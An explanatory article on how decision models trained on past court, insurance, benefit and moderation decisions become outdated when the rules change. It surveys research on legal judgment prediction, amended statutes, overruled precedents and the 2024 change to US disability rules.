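# Keeping models trained on past decisions current when institutional rules change

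## What goes out of date when the rules change?

Courts, insurers, benefit agencies and online platforms decide large numbers of similar cases under written rules. Many now use decision models, which learn from past institutional decisions to predict, recommend or make new ones. These models work only as long as old decisions are a good guide to new ones. A rule change is an amendment, repeal, overruling or policy revision that alters the right outcome of some cases. Old decisions are then no longer a good guide for those cases, even if they were all correct when officials made them, but they remain a good guide for the rest.

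The standard task in law is legal judgment prediction, in which a model reads the facts of a case and predicts what the court will decide. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) reports that large datasets such as China's CAIL2018, a collection of criminal judgments, let researchers train models that assign legal labels to descriptions of facts with high precision. If the legislature raises the sum at which a theft counts as serious, the old judgments still classify thefts above the old threshold as serious.

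Health insurers use similar tools for prior authorization, the approval a doctor must obtain before the insurer will pay for a treatment. Fox, in *HCSC AI-enabled prior auth tool reduces claims submissions to 6 minutes*, describes an American insurer whose algorithm approves requests by referring to past authorizations and claims. The tool cannot deny requests, and those it does not approve go to the insurer's staff. If the insurer widens its coverage, an out-of-date tool of this kind delays approval of newly covered treatments by sending them to staff, and if the insurer narrows its coverage, the tool keeps approving treatments that the new policy excludes. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, write that such tools underperform partly because their training data miss updates to coverage policies. They also warn that models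 trained on past denials entrench bad ones, which is a separate problem because those denials were already wrong when the insurer issued them.

The United States Social Security Administration (SSA) uses a predictive model to find new disability claims where "a favorable disability determination is highly likely" (SSA, *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD)*), so that staff can decide them in days. The model predicts the agency's own decisions, which a new disability standard would change. Social media moderation models can also depend on past decisions, and they keep learning from new ones. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that human reviewers make the final call on doubtful posts and that the company's technology can learn from each decision, becoming accurate after thousands of them. Meta's policies change over the same period, so those decisions may not all follow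 the same policy.

### Three kinds of system

A classifier trained on decisions contains no statement of the rule. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) describe how platforms usually build one: experts write guidelines, human annotators label content under them, and the platform trains a model on the labels. Training adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, until the output matches the labelled examples. The guidelines therefore affect the weights only through the labels. When the platform rewrites a guideline, the model stays the same, and it has no line stating the old rule that an engineer could edit.

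A large language model can learn outdated rules even if nobody trained it on case files, because its general training text included statutes, commentaries and judgments from before the change. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three chatbots on 60 cases of Indian contract law. They scored between 80% and 100% on settled topics such as offer and acceptance. On ten cases about specific relief, which depended on a 2018 amendment and related recent decisions, ChatGPT scored 70%, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%. The suspected cause, which the paper calls "precedent overfitting", is that the larger body of older case law outweighs the newer statute. The result is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it, because with ten cases the best and worst chatbots differ by only two answers, and recent law may also be harder in itself.

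Users can give a language model a rule that its weights lack by including the current policy in the prompt, which is the text the model receives as input. Retrieval means looking up texts or earlier cases and giving them to the model with the case to be decided.

Risk scores need separate treatment because they predict a person's behaviour. A score that estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date is trained on records of what earlier defendants did, and those records remain accurate when the law changes. A rule change can still affect the score in other ways. A bail reform may alter who is released and how released people behave, or the court may start using the same score for a different purpose. The formula below therefore covers classifiers and language models that reproduce decisions, but not risk scores.

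### How large the error is

Let x stand for the facts of a case and y for its right outcome. The rule in force at time t is a function r_t that assigns an outcome to each set of facts:

y = r_t(x)

Suppose a model has learned the old rule perfectly, so that its output is r_old(x) for every case. After the change the right outcome is r_new(x). The model errs exactly where the two functions disagree, and its error rate is the probability that a randomly drawn case falls there:

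stale error rate = P(r_old(x) ≠ r_new(x))

A rule change affects the cases that the old and new rules decide differently. In *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015) use the probability of such a case to measure how far a rule has moved between one step and the next, with the distribution of cases held fixed. After several changes, the share of cases that the first and last rules decide differently is at most the sum of the shares affected by each change. It can be smaller, because a later change may affect the same cases again or reverse an earlier one.

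In a hypothetical benefit program, the monthly income limit rises from $1,500 to $1,800 and no other rule changes. Of 10,000 applicants, 600 become eligible because their incomes fall between the old and new limits. A model that perfectly reproduces the old rule still decides the other 9,400 cases correctly, so its accuracy is 94%, but it wrongly refuses all 600 newly eligible people. An agency that tracks only overall accuracy would see the same modest drop as if the model had made 600 random errors across all applicants.

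Real models already make some errors, which changes the calculation slightly. Where a case has only two possible outcomes, a model that got an affected case wrong under the old rule gets it right by accident under the new one. If the model in the example had made errors on 5% of cases, evenly spread, its new error rate would be 10.4%, made up of 5% of the unaffected cases and 95% of the affected ones. Errors are rarely spread this evenly, because a learned threshold is usually imprecise and mistakes cluster around it.

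An amendment can also affect no cases. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) found that 67% of Thai Supreme Court decisions cite law that has since been amended or repealed. But it also found that language models that read the wrong version scored lower only when the amendment had changed the rule itself, not just its wording.

In machine learning, concept drift is a change in the right answer for the same input. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) defines the pure form as a change in P(y|x), the distribution of outcomes given the facts, while P(x), the distribution of the facts themselves, stays the same. A change in P(x) alone is often called virtual drift or covariate drift. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) illustrates it with a business that makes predictions about customers from socio-economic factors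 while its customer base changes. For the benefit, an example would be a factory closure that brings in many applicants with very low incomes. The model may do badly on them if it saw few such people in training, but every old decision remains a correct example, and more decisions made under the same rules will help. If the limit itself changes, training on more decisions made under the old limit makes the model worse.

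The two often occur together, and *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) treats the combination as a separate case. A more generous rule attracts people who had no reason to apply before. When the British government announced a higher earnings limit for Carer's Allowance, a benefit for people who look after a disabled, ill or older person, Carers UK estimated that 60,000 more carers could claim it. In the invented example, if 500 more people with incomes between 1,500 and 1,800 dollars apply, the affected cases become 1,100 of 10,500, and the old model's accuracy falls to 89.5%. An agency that estimates the old model's error rate from last year's applicants will therefore underestimate it.

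### Kinds of rule change

Legal scholars and computer scientists classify changes in different ways. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) classifies them by cause. A court's conclusion may shift because of changes in society's normative premises, the text of the law, the highest court's interpretation of it, or the factual and economic background. *LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues) classifies them by the part of a statute that changes, distinguishing changes of scope, conditions and sentence. Anyone who maintains a decision model needs to know whether the old cases can be reused with new outcomes. A program can relabel them if the new rule is precise enough to compute and the files record every fact it depends on, but either condition can fail.

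A changed threshold is the easiest kind of rule change to handle. In April 2025, the amount carers in Scotland could earn and still receive Carer Support Payment rose from £151 to £196 a week, according to the Scottish Government's *Change to earnings limit for carers*. The limit for Carer's Allowance, also £196 from that month, rose to £204 in April 2026, according to Carers UK's *Don't miss out*. A program can rerun old claims against any of these limits if the file holds the actual earnings. If the file shows only that a clerk ticked a box marked "over the limit", the program can't tell whether the earnings were under a later, higher limit.

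When a rule gains a new exception, the difficulty is usually whether the old files record the facts it depends on. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026), a study of language models and German statutes, gives an example where they do. German police once needed a judge's order for a blood sample unless delay endangered the investigation, but since 24 August 2017 they have been able to order one themselves for certain traffic offences. The file names the offence, so a program can find the cases. But suppose that a benefit agency lifts the income limit for applicants who care for a disabled relative, and that it never asked about relatives on its forms. The old files cannot show who would qualify. Court judgments pose a similar difficulty, because judges write them after reaching a decision and have little reason to set out facts that made no difference under the rule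 at the time.

When the rules add a new category, the model has no past examples of it to learn from. Ukraine added collaboration with the aggressor state to its criminal code in 2022, so no earlier judgment could carry that label. A classifier with a fixed list of outputs cannot produce the new label until engineers add it. People can look for matching conduct in old files, but they have to read the files to find it, and most conduct that was lawful at the time never reached a court.

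Repeal tends to make rules simpler. The United Kingdom's two-child limit restricted the child element of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, to a claimant's first two children unless an exception applied. Parliament removed the limit from 6 April 2026, and DWP's *ADM Memo 03/26* (2026), written for the officials who decide claims, notes that they no longer need to consider the order of the children or the exceptions. Because the new rule uses fewer facts, past cases can be relabelled mechanically as long as the file lists every child. But the repeal doesn't raise every award. *Universal Credit claimants statistics on the two child limit policy, April 2026* (2026) counts 436,780 households that can expect a higher award, 91% of the total, so a script that raised the award in every file would be wrong about the other 9%.

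All of this is harder when a standard changes. If a statute that required "reasonable" efforts to find work now requires "all reasonable" efforts, or if an agency keeps the word and tells its staff to read it more strictly, r_new is only a phrase until officials have applied it to a fair number of cases. Until then, no program can compute it, the stale error rate is unknown, and experts who relabel old files are forecasting how their colleagues will decide. Moderation policies contain many such terms. Palla and colleagues observe that annotators disagree even under a fixed guideline and that relabelling old data after a revision is often impractical.

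An overruled precedent falls between the easy changes and the hard ones. The statute's text stays the same, so the change has to be picked up from the court's decision and not from a comparison of statute versions. Citations lead to the cases that followed the old precedent. If the new holding is a bright line (for example, a limitation period now runs from discovery of the damage instead of from the act) and the files give both dates, a program can work out how each case would come out under the new rule. If the court replaced one balancing test with another, lawyers must reread each case, and they will find some that would have come out the same way on a different ground.

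### Stale and premature errors

When a rule changes, a model can make a stale error, applying the old rule to a case that the new one governs, or a premature error, applying the new rule to a case that the old one still governs. The correct rule is the version in force, meaning the text that was legally valid on the date that counts for the case. Prior and colleagues study both errors in language models and call them "post-cutoff staleness" and "recency bias". In one of their test cases, a German tenant objects by email in February 2025 to the termination of a lease. Until the end of 2024 the objection had to be in writing and signed by hand, but since 1 January 2025 an email is enough, so a model that declares the objection invalid makes a stale error. In another, a police officer orders a blood sample in March 2017 although a judge is available. The order was unlawful under the rule then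 in force, and a model that approves it under the exception introduced that August makes a premature error.

Premature errors, in which a model applies a new rule to a case the old rule still governs, are easy to overlook because the model's answer matches the current law. They also occur well after a change takes effect. In Universal Credit, the two-child limit ended for monthly assessment periods that began on or after 6 April 2026. On 10 April, an official working on a period that began on 20 March still had to apply the limit.

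Replacing the old model on the day a new rule takes effect can increase errors if the old rule still governs earlier claims. Suppose a higher income limit applies only to claims made after it took effect, and that of the 10,000 claims pending in the following month, 3,000 are new and 7,000 are older. If 6% of each group fall between the two limits, the old model wrongly applies the old limit to 180 new claims, while a model that applies the new limit to everything gets 420 older claims wrong. The new model makes fewer errors only once more than half of the pending claims fall under the new rule. A system that checks the date of each claim and applies the matching limit avoids both kinds of error.

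## How do models of court decisions cope with amended law and overruled precedents?

Courts publish dated decisions, so legal judgment prediction offers the most direct evidence of what a rule change does to a model. Researchers usually treat the task as classification. *Chinese AI and Law dataset (CAIL2018)*, a catalogue entry by the computational law research project COHUBICOL, describes a collection of Chinese criminal judgments that pairs the facts of each case with three labels: the article of law the court cited, the charge and the prison term. A model learns to predict the labels from the facts, and researchers score it on judgments held back from training. *A Short Survey of Viewing Large Language Models in Legal Aspect* (2023) observes that such scores often assume "closed labels and a fixed data distribution". A rule change can break both assumptions by altering the list of possible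 outcomes and by making new cases differ from the training cases.

Standard tests rarely reveal how well models cope with changes in the law. Ovcharov (2026), in *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, notes that three widely used collections of legal tests, LexGLUE, LEXTREME and SCALE, split their data at random, so models are trained and tested on judgments from the same years. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and found that 44 cite statutes in their answers, but only nine record which version of the statute the answer relies on, and none grades a model on the version. A model that applies a repealed article can therefore earn full marks if the answer key is equally out of date.

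*TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) collected 14,325 Taiwanese criminal judgments from 2013 to 2024 and tested 13 language models on a sample of them. The models predicted the type of verdict and the sentence reasonably well but had trouble citing the exact articles. Because the judgments span twelve years, some of the correct answers may rest on wording that the legislature has since replaced, even if no one made a mistake. Those answers are scored the same way as the rest.

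### Testing a model on a revised statute

When a revised law takes effect, no court has yet applied it, so there are no judgments to supply labels for testing a model on it. LawShift, which Han and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, gets around this problem with metamorphic tests. A metamorphic test changes an input or rule in a known way and checks whether the model's output changes, or stays the same, as it should. The tester only needs to know how the two outputs should relate, which is often clear from the revision itself.

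Suppose a hypothetical statute punishes public officials who accept bribes, and the legislature extends it to managers of private companies. The model's answer should change for a private hospital's manager who took a bribe, because only the revised statute covers him. It should stay the same for a minister who took a bribe, because he is guilty under both versions. No court ruling is needed to confirm either expectation.

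To produce such tests systematically, Han and colleagues split each article of law into six components: the subject (who can commit the offence), the action, the object, the objective condition (outward circumstances, such as the value of stolen goods), the subjective condition (the offender's state of mind, such as intent) and the sentence. A revision can widen or narrow the scope of a component, add or remove a condition, or change the length of a sentence. Combining these gave 31 types of revision. For each type, the dataset contains the original and revised articles and two matching sets of cases. A model passes a test if it gives the expected output for the edited facts.

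Han and colleagues tested five models, including conventional neural networks, pretrained text models and large language models. All were reliable when the outcome should stay the same but did much worse when the revision called for a different one. The large language models adapted better only when the revision changed the sentence.

The good results on unchanged outcomes are weak evidence that a model has taken the revision into account. A model that ignored it completely would pass every test in which the answer should stay the same and fail every test in which it should change, and the observed results lean that way. An average over all the tests would therefore mostly reflect how many of each kind the researchers included. In the benefit example above, where 6% of applicants fell between two income limits, a model that ignored the new limit still scored 94%. For rule changes, the main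 measure is the pass rate on outcomes that should change, and the other pass rate is a check that the model hasn't become erratic.

Han and colleagues also compared explicit revisions with implicit ones, which rephrase the article. In the bribery example, an explicit revision would add "and managers of private companies", while an implicit one might replace "public officials" with "anyone who manages the affairs of others". All five models did better on the explicit versions. The researchers conclude that the models may be matching keywords instead of working out what the article means. That is plausible, but reworded rules also tend to be vaguer about what they cover, so some of the difference could come from cases where the expected answer is debatable.

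Part of the explanation is how the models receive the law. Han and colleagues report that a model's architecture is critical to how well it adapts. A classifier that takes only the facts as input receives no information about a revised article, however well it was trained. A language model that reads the article along with the facts does receive the new text, and a new maximum sentence is the easiest change for it to pick up because it can copy the number. Chen and colleagues describe the failures in LawShift as a return to outdated legal concepts from the training data. The results fit that account, but they would also fit a model that makes little use of any version of the article. A tester could distinguish the two explanations by giving the model an article that differs from both the old and the new law and checking which rule its answer follows.

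*Which Changes Matter?* (2026) also uses this pairing of tests, but on the facts of a case, with some edits that should change which statute applies and others that should not. Passing these tests is no evidence that a model can handle an amendment, because the law stays fixed throughout and a model that has learned the old rule perfectly would do very well.

### Changed rules or changed cases?

LawShift isolates the effect of a revision by constructing the revision itself. Real court data show how much performance can drop in practice, but they mix the effects of rule changes with those of everything else that happens over the years. Ovcharov studied 428,075 Ukrainian civil and commercial decisions from three periods: 2008 to 2013, before the war; 2014 to 2021, from Russia's annexation of Crimea onwards; and 2022 to 2026, after the full-scale invasion. He fine-tuned four versions of XLM-RoBERTa,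 a multilingual text model, on each period in turn. Each model predicted from the facts section of a decision whether the court had granted the claim in full, granted it in part or dismissed it.

He scored the models by macro-F1. The F1 score for one outcome combines two shares: how many of the model's predictions of that outcome are right, and how many of the cases with that outcome the model finds. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the three outcomes. Random guessing among three equally common outcomes would score about 33. These are the results for the smaller general-purpose version, averaged over three training runs:

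| Training period | Score on 2008–2013 | Score on 2014–2021 | Score on 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2013 | 67.2 | 55.2 | 46.9 |
| 2014–2021 | 69.2 | 64.1 | 48.4 |
| 2022–2026 | 69.3 | 65.6 | 60.3 |

The model that learned from pre-war decisions lost 20.3 points on decisions from 2022 onwards. A larger version lost 27.2 points, falling from 68.2 to 41.0, which is not far above guessing. Two attempts to reduce the drop achieved little. Versions pretrained on legal texts lost only 11 to 12 points, but they started from much lower scores. First training the smaller model on Swiss judgments raised its scores in all three periods, but the drop was still 21.3 points.

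Judging from the table, changed rules account for at most roughly 13.4 of the 20.3 points. Even the model trained on the latest period scored only 60.3 on it, so the recent cases are harder to predict whatever the training data. That difficulty accounts for 6.9 points of the drop. The other 13.4 points are what a model gains by learning from recent decisions. Changed rules may explain only part of that gain, because recent decisions also contain new kinds of dispute and new vocabulary. For the larger model, the same subtraction gives 9.1 points for harder cases and 18.1 for learning from recent decisions.

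In the first column of the table, the model trained on wartime decisions did as well on pre-war cases as the model trained on pre-war decisions. (Its two-point lead means little, since the paper's two sets of scores for models tested on their own period differ by up to three points.) If new rules had reversed the outcome of many ordinary disputes, a model trained under those rules would have made premature errors on the old cases and scored lower. Few pre-war cases therefore seem to be affected cases.

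That inference doesn't carry over to the wartime cases. A rule suspending penalties for late payment during martial law, for example, would change the outcome of many claims from 2023 but none from 2010, when there was no martial law. A pre-war model would apply the old rule to the 2023 claims and get them wrong, while a wartime model would still predict the 2010 claims correctly. An influx of unfamiliar disputes would produce much the same asymmetry. Separating the two explanations would require comparing wartime claims under amended articles with wartime claims under unchanged ones, or having lawyers decide a sample of wartime cases under the old law.

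Ovcharov's explanation is that legal language is "additive": legislatures keep adding rules and seldom abolish old ones completely, so recent decisions contain most of what a model needs for earlier ones. The dataset contains no criminal cases, so charges of collaboration with the enemy, which he lists among the developments new to a pre-war model, cannot explain these scores. The smaller model's F1 score fell by 21.8 points for dismissed claims, against 10.4 for claims granted in part. He attributes the larger fall to new grounds for dismissal under martial law, which is reasonable, but the scores don't show which grounds the judges relied on.

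His experiments with the order of training suggest something similar. When he fine-tuned the larger model on the three periods in chronological order, it gained 19.0 points on the latest period and lost nothing on the earliest. In reverse order, it lost 12.2 points on the latest period. One would expect the model to keep its performance on the earliest period if the newer and older decisions seldom conflict. These results come from two training runs in chronological order and one in reverse.

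Changes in how judges draft their decisions are another possible cause. In every period, a much simpler classifier based on word counts outscored all four neural models, reaching 86.5 on pre-war decisions. Ovcharov suggests that it benefits from reading the full text, where it can pick up phrases that state the outcome. If the facts sections contain such phrases, a change in drafting could lower the scores even if rules and disputes stayed the same. His labels also depend on drafting, because a program extracted them by searching the operative part of each decision for set wording.

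### Chatbots and an amendment from 2018

A language model may miss an amendment because the legislature passed it after the model's training ended. Prior and colleagues found that models in this situation confidently applied superseded German provisions. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, the Indian contract-law study described earlier, concerns an amendment that was already years old when the researchers tested the chatbots in early 2026. Before 2018, Indian judges could choose whether to order specific performance, which means making a party carry out a contract instead of paying damages. The Specific Relief (Amendment) Act made such orders the normal remedy, subject to exceptions.

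The chatbots got 50% to 70% of the ten cases on the amendment right, which is lower than their scores on offer and acceptance. They did only slightly better on ten cases about damages and contract terms, where the law was settled. ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2, got eight of those right, Perplexity seven and Meta AI six, each one more than on the amendment. A difference of one case is far too small to show that the amendment caused it.

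Not all ten cases tested the amendment. The study's list marks one, about deadlines in property contracts, as a control. Another, about later purchasers of the same property, rests on a 1954 judgment.

The study also describes different kinds of error. In one case, a seller breaks a contract, and the buyer hires a replacement without notice and sues for the cost. The amended Act requires at least 30 days' written notice, so the buyer should lose. Perplexity invented a "7-day cure period", whereas an error caused by outdated law would have applied a rule that once existed. Another case depended on whether the amendment covers contracts made before it. India's Supreme Court held in 2022 that it does not, then recalled that judgment in 2024 and left the question unsettled. Meta AI treated the question as settled and rated its confidence at ten out of ten. The outdated source in this case was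 the 2022 judgment, as the statute's text had not changed.

The researchers suspect that the volume of older case law causes the errors, but say they cannot establish this because they had no access to the models' weights or to the ranking of search results. Perplexity's answers are a particular problem for the theory because it searches the web for each question, so its errors may come from the pages it found or from how it used them. A better test would first check whether a model knows both versions of the law, as *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) does for Chinese civil law, and then whether it picks the right one.

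The study's evidence on confidence is firmer because it covers all 60 cases. Each chatbot had to rate its confidence from one to ten. Meta AI gave a nine or ten to all 19 of its wrong answers, Perplexity to nine of its 14, and ChatGPT to four of its seven. The prompt had asked each chatbot to answer as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict, which may have raised the ratings. Still, a user who relied on the ratings to catch errors would have missed most of them.

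### Why overruling is harder to learn

When a legislature amends an article, publishers replace the old wording in the current edition of the code, so anyone who looks it up finds the new rule. But a court that overrules a precedent leaves the old opinion unchanged. Readers cannot tell from that opinion that it has lost its force, because the overruling is in a separate opinion, which may come decades later. The record may also contain thousands of later opinions that cited the old case with approval. If 2,000 opinions relied on a precedent before a court overruled it and 50 have noted the overruling since, training data that includes all of them has 40 opinions relying on the old rule for each one that notes the overruling.

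A court may also overrule only one holding of an earlier case and leave the others binding. Lawyers check for this with citators, commercial services that track how later courts have treated each case. *Validate Your Authority* (2026) describes how these services mark doubtful cases with coloured flags, and tests whether language models can make the classifications that the flags represent. The opinions themselves carry no such flags, so a model trained on their raw text has to infer the status of every precedent from other opinions that discuss it.

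Korean data suggest that language models recognise a new interpretation by the Supreme Court less reliably than a change in the text of the law. Jung and colleagues gave models a summary of a judgment and a description of what had changed, then asked which of four causes explained the shift in the courts' conclusion, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the cause was a change in the text of the law, GPT-5 chose correctly in 71% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in about 90%, both at a low setting for reasoning effort. When the cause was a new interpretation by the Supreme Court, the figures were 54% and 45%. At the minimal setting, these last two figures dropped to 24% and 15%, no better than chance, and Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, scored 8% on these cases.

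Only 26 of the 100 questions concerned a new interpretation, and some of the shortfall reflects a preference for particular answers. GPT-5 tended to choose changed facts as the cause, and Gemini tended to choose changed social norms. This raises a model's score on the cause it favours and lowers its score on the others, though both models still did well on changes in the text of the law. The gain from extra reasoning is more encouraging, since it suggests that the models had the information they needed and could use it better.

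### Recalling and reading an overruling

A model can learn of an overruling from its training data or from an opinion included in the prompt. Models did badly in early tests that relied on training data alone. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, asked four language models questions about American federal cases without supplying any texts. On questions whose answers the researchers could look up, GPT-4 gave false answers 58% of the time and Llama 2 did so 88% of the time. One of the harder tasks was to name the year in which the Supreme Court had explicitly overruled each of 279 decisions. The researchers also asked questions with false premises, including some about the overruling of decisions that no court had ever overruled, and the models often accepted the premises.

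The researchers also tested the models' knowledge of precedent more generally by giving them the names of two Supreme Court cases and asking whether the later one agreed with the earlier. The models were wrong about half the time. The cases agreed in 2,839 of the 5,000 pairs, so always answering "agree" would have been wrong only 43% of the time.

Those models are now outdated, but more recent ones still recalled case law unreliably. Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, asked 21 models to supply case authorities without access to sources. On the tasks that depended most on recall, 20 of the 21 gave concrete but misleading answers more than 94% of the time, and neither larger size nor training on legal text helped much. The benchmark does not measure whether models know if a case still stands, but a model that cannot recall which case governs a point is a poor source on whether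 a court has since overruled it.

If the prompt contains the overruling opinion, the model does not have to remember it. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested models under this condition, using 236 pairs of overruling and overruled cases from the United States Supreme Court. Each model was given the full text of the overruling case, typically around 17,600 words, and three tasks. In the first, the model had to name every case that the opinion overruled. In the second, it had to confirm that the newer case had overruled the older one, answering "true", "false" or "unknown". The third swapped the two cases, asking whether the older one had overruled the newer one, which is impossible. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

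| Model | Names the overruled case or cases | Confirms the overruling | Rejects the reversed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2 | 75.4 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3 | 42.4 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5 | 6.4 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8 | 11.9 | 91.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.1 | 1.3 | 97.5 |

The last column is easy to overrate because the right answer is always "false", and a program that always printed "false" would score 100%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that success on this task requires only a basic sense of chronology and no understanding of the opinion.

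The other two columns are harder to reconcile. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the right cases in long opinions 73% of the time but confirmed named cases only 42% of the time, although confirming should be easier, so the form of the question had a large effect on the result. It answered "unknown" to 131 of the 236 confirmation questions. GPT-5, the other of the two best models, answered "unknown" only three times but denied 55 overrulings that had taken place. When a court or insurer uses a model to check its precedents, a lawyer will read the opinion after an "unknown", but a false denial leaves an overruled case in use.

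When the models had to name the overruled cases, they made three kinds of error. Sometimes they left cases out. *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled two decisions on evidence about victims at sentencing, *Booth v. Maryland* and *South Carolina v. Gathers*, but one model named only *Gathers*. Sometimes they named a case that the opinion mentions but doesn't overrule. And sometimes they named a case that doesn't appear in the opinion at all. For *Garland v. Washington*, decided in 1914, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite named a case from 1925, although it rejected such impossible sequences 92% of the time when asked about them directly.

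The models were also less accurate on older overrulings. GPT-5 named the right cases 82% of the time for overrulings between 1954 and 2025, 54% for 1882 to 1953 and 35% for 1810 to 1881. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell far less, from 75% to 72% and then 65%. The oldest group contains only 17 pairs. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to archaic language, unfamiliar citation styles and training data that consist mostly of modern texts.

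Memory could also partly explain GPT-5's 82% accuracy on modern cases. Modern overrulings are well known and may appear many times in the training data, so a model could name the overruled case without finding it in the opinion. The test cannot rule this out, because all the cases are public. This matters for keeping a model current, since a decision issued last week has modern language but is not yet in any training data. Accuracy on such a decision could be lower than 82%.

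The test is also easier in some respects than what a decision model has to do. Zhang and colleagues included only cases in which a majority of the Court explicitly overruled a precedent, and left out those in which it limited or distinguished one. Their tasks end once the model has identified the overruled case. A decision model must also work out which holding was overruled, what replaced it and how the new holding applies to a claimant whose facts resemble those of neither case. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and later models may well read opinions more accurately, but a high score on naming overruled cases would not show that a model can carry out these further steps.

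## What happens in benefits, insurance and bail?

Court judgments are public, so researchers can train a model on one period and test it on the next. Benefit agencies and insurers keep their case files private, so researchers can instead take a documented rule change and work out which cases it would cause the kind of model the institution uses to get wrong. Bail courts have released some figures on outcomes, but these concern risk scores, which predict behaviour rather than official decisions.

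### From 15 years of past work to five

The United States Social Security Administration decides disability claims in five steps. In the first three, it checks whether the claimant is working, whether the impairment is severe, and whether it is as serious as those on an official list, in which case the claimant qualifies. At step four, the agency refuses anyone who can still do a relevant past job. At step five, it considers whether the remaining claimants could adjust to other work, given their age, education and experience. Until 2024, a job was relevant if the claimant had done it in the past 15 years. The agency's *Intermediate Improvement to the Disability Adjudication Process* (2024) cut this to five years and excluded jobs that started and stopped in fewer than 30 days, but left the first three steps unchanged.

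The Social Security Administration's *Instructions for Reopening a Prior Final Determination or Decision* give staff an example of an affected case. A claimant born in 1965, who had not finished high school, last worked in a warehouse in January 2019. On 17 March 2024 the agency refused the claim at step four because the claimant could still do warehouse work. Under the new definition that job no longer counts, because it ended more than five years before the decision. The claimant then fits the agency's "no work" profile, for older people with limited education and no relevant past work, and qualifies for benefits. A decision model trained on files like this one would have learned that being able to do a job from six or ten years ago leads to a refusal.

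The outcome also depends on when the agency decides. If it had applied the new rule to the same claimant in mid-January 2024, the warehouse job would still have fallen within the five years, and the claim would have failed. A model that receives a list of past jobs without the time between each job and the decision can't represent this rule, no matter how many new decisions it is trained on.

Finding the affected files is fairly easy because the instructions define them as claims the agency refused at step four or five, where the refusal depended on work that no longer counts. Working out the new outcome is harder. When an old job no longer counts at step four, the claim moves to step five, but a file that ended at step four contains no finding on step five. The warehouse worker's case is simple only because the "no work" profile decides it. For a younger claimant with more schooling, an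 official would have to assess what other work the person could do.

The agency expects the change to add about 20,000 people a year to Social Security Disability Insurance, the programme for people with a work record, which has recently admitted at least 540,000 a year. A model that reproduced the old rule perfectly would therefore miss up to 3.6% of the people who now qualify. Its overall accuracy would barely change, because those 20,000 people are about 1% or less of the millions of disability claims the agency decides each year. The forecast leaves out extra awards under Supplemental Security Income, the agency's means-tested benefit.

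The rule also changed the application forms, which complicates the prediction. Claimants now report fewer old jobs, so a model that uses the form may not receive the job from eight years ago that would have led it to predict a refusal. It could then give the right answer without having learned the new rule. But a form with no older jobs used to suggest that the person had not worked in those years, and now it may only mean that the form no longer covers them. If the model learned to associate long gaps in employment with a particular outcome, it will misread many new claimants. Claims already pending when the rule changed could still include the longer job history, so the model would receive both kinds of form for a while.

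### Which of the agency's models would notice?

The effect of a rule change depends on what each model predicts. Quick Disability Determinations, the fast-track system described earlier, has run nationwide since February 2008. According to *Quick Disability Determination Cases*, claims it flags go to a specially trained adjudicator within one working day. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes the system as looking for impairments that usually result in an award. Claims based on such impairments probably tend to succeed at step three, before adjudicators consider past work, so the 2024 change should affect few of them.

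The Social Security Administration (2024) states in an inventory of its AI systems that it "routinely refines" the fast-track model to reflect recent applicants. These updates help with a rule change only once they include decisions officials made under the new rule.

The inventory also lists the PATH model, which looks for claims likely to succeed at a hearing and sends them to judges or senior adjudicators for priority review. It is probably more exposed, because a claim normally reaches a hearing after the agency has refused it twice. By then, many of the clearest medical cases have already succeeded, and the rest are more likely to depend on the claimant's past work. An error caused by training on outdated decisions would leave a newly eligible claimant waiting longer, though a person would still decide the claim.

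Other models in the inventory flag decisions that are likely to be wrong for staff to check. If one of these relied on work history and still followed the old rule, it could flag correct awards and fail to flag refusals in which officials had missed the change and wrongly counted a ten-year-old job.

There appears to be no public measurement of how any of these models performed before and after June 2024. An older model gives some idea of how much error is tolerable when ordering a queue. Glaze and colleagues report that it estimated each pending claim's chance of an award from a few recorded characteristics. It marked 10% of cases as likely awards when the usual rate of fully favourable decisions was 2.5% to 3%. Officials still found it useful, because likely awards moved ahead in the queue. A model that only orders cases can be badly wrong about the overall award rate and still be useful,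 but a rule change like the one in 2024 also disturbs the order, because it raises some claimants' chances but not others'.

### When the rules are written as code

The agency also has systems that contain the rules explicitly. Glaze and colleagues describe a decision tree that its Appeals Council, the last level of appeal inside the agency, built to guide staff through about 2,000 possible types of decision. In a system like this, an engineer can find the branch on past work, replace 15 years with five and add the 30-day test. The system can then apply the new rule to the next case, even if no cases have yet been decided under it. But someone has to write out every branch, which is difficult where policy is vague or covers thousands of situations. Learned models avoid that work because they need only labelled outcomes.

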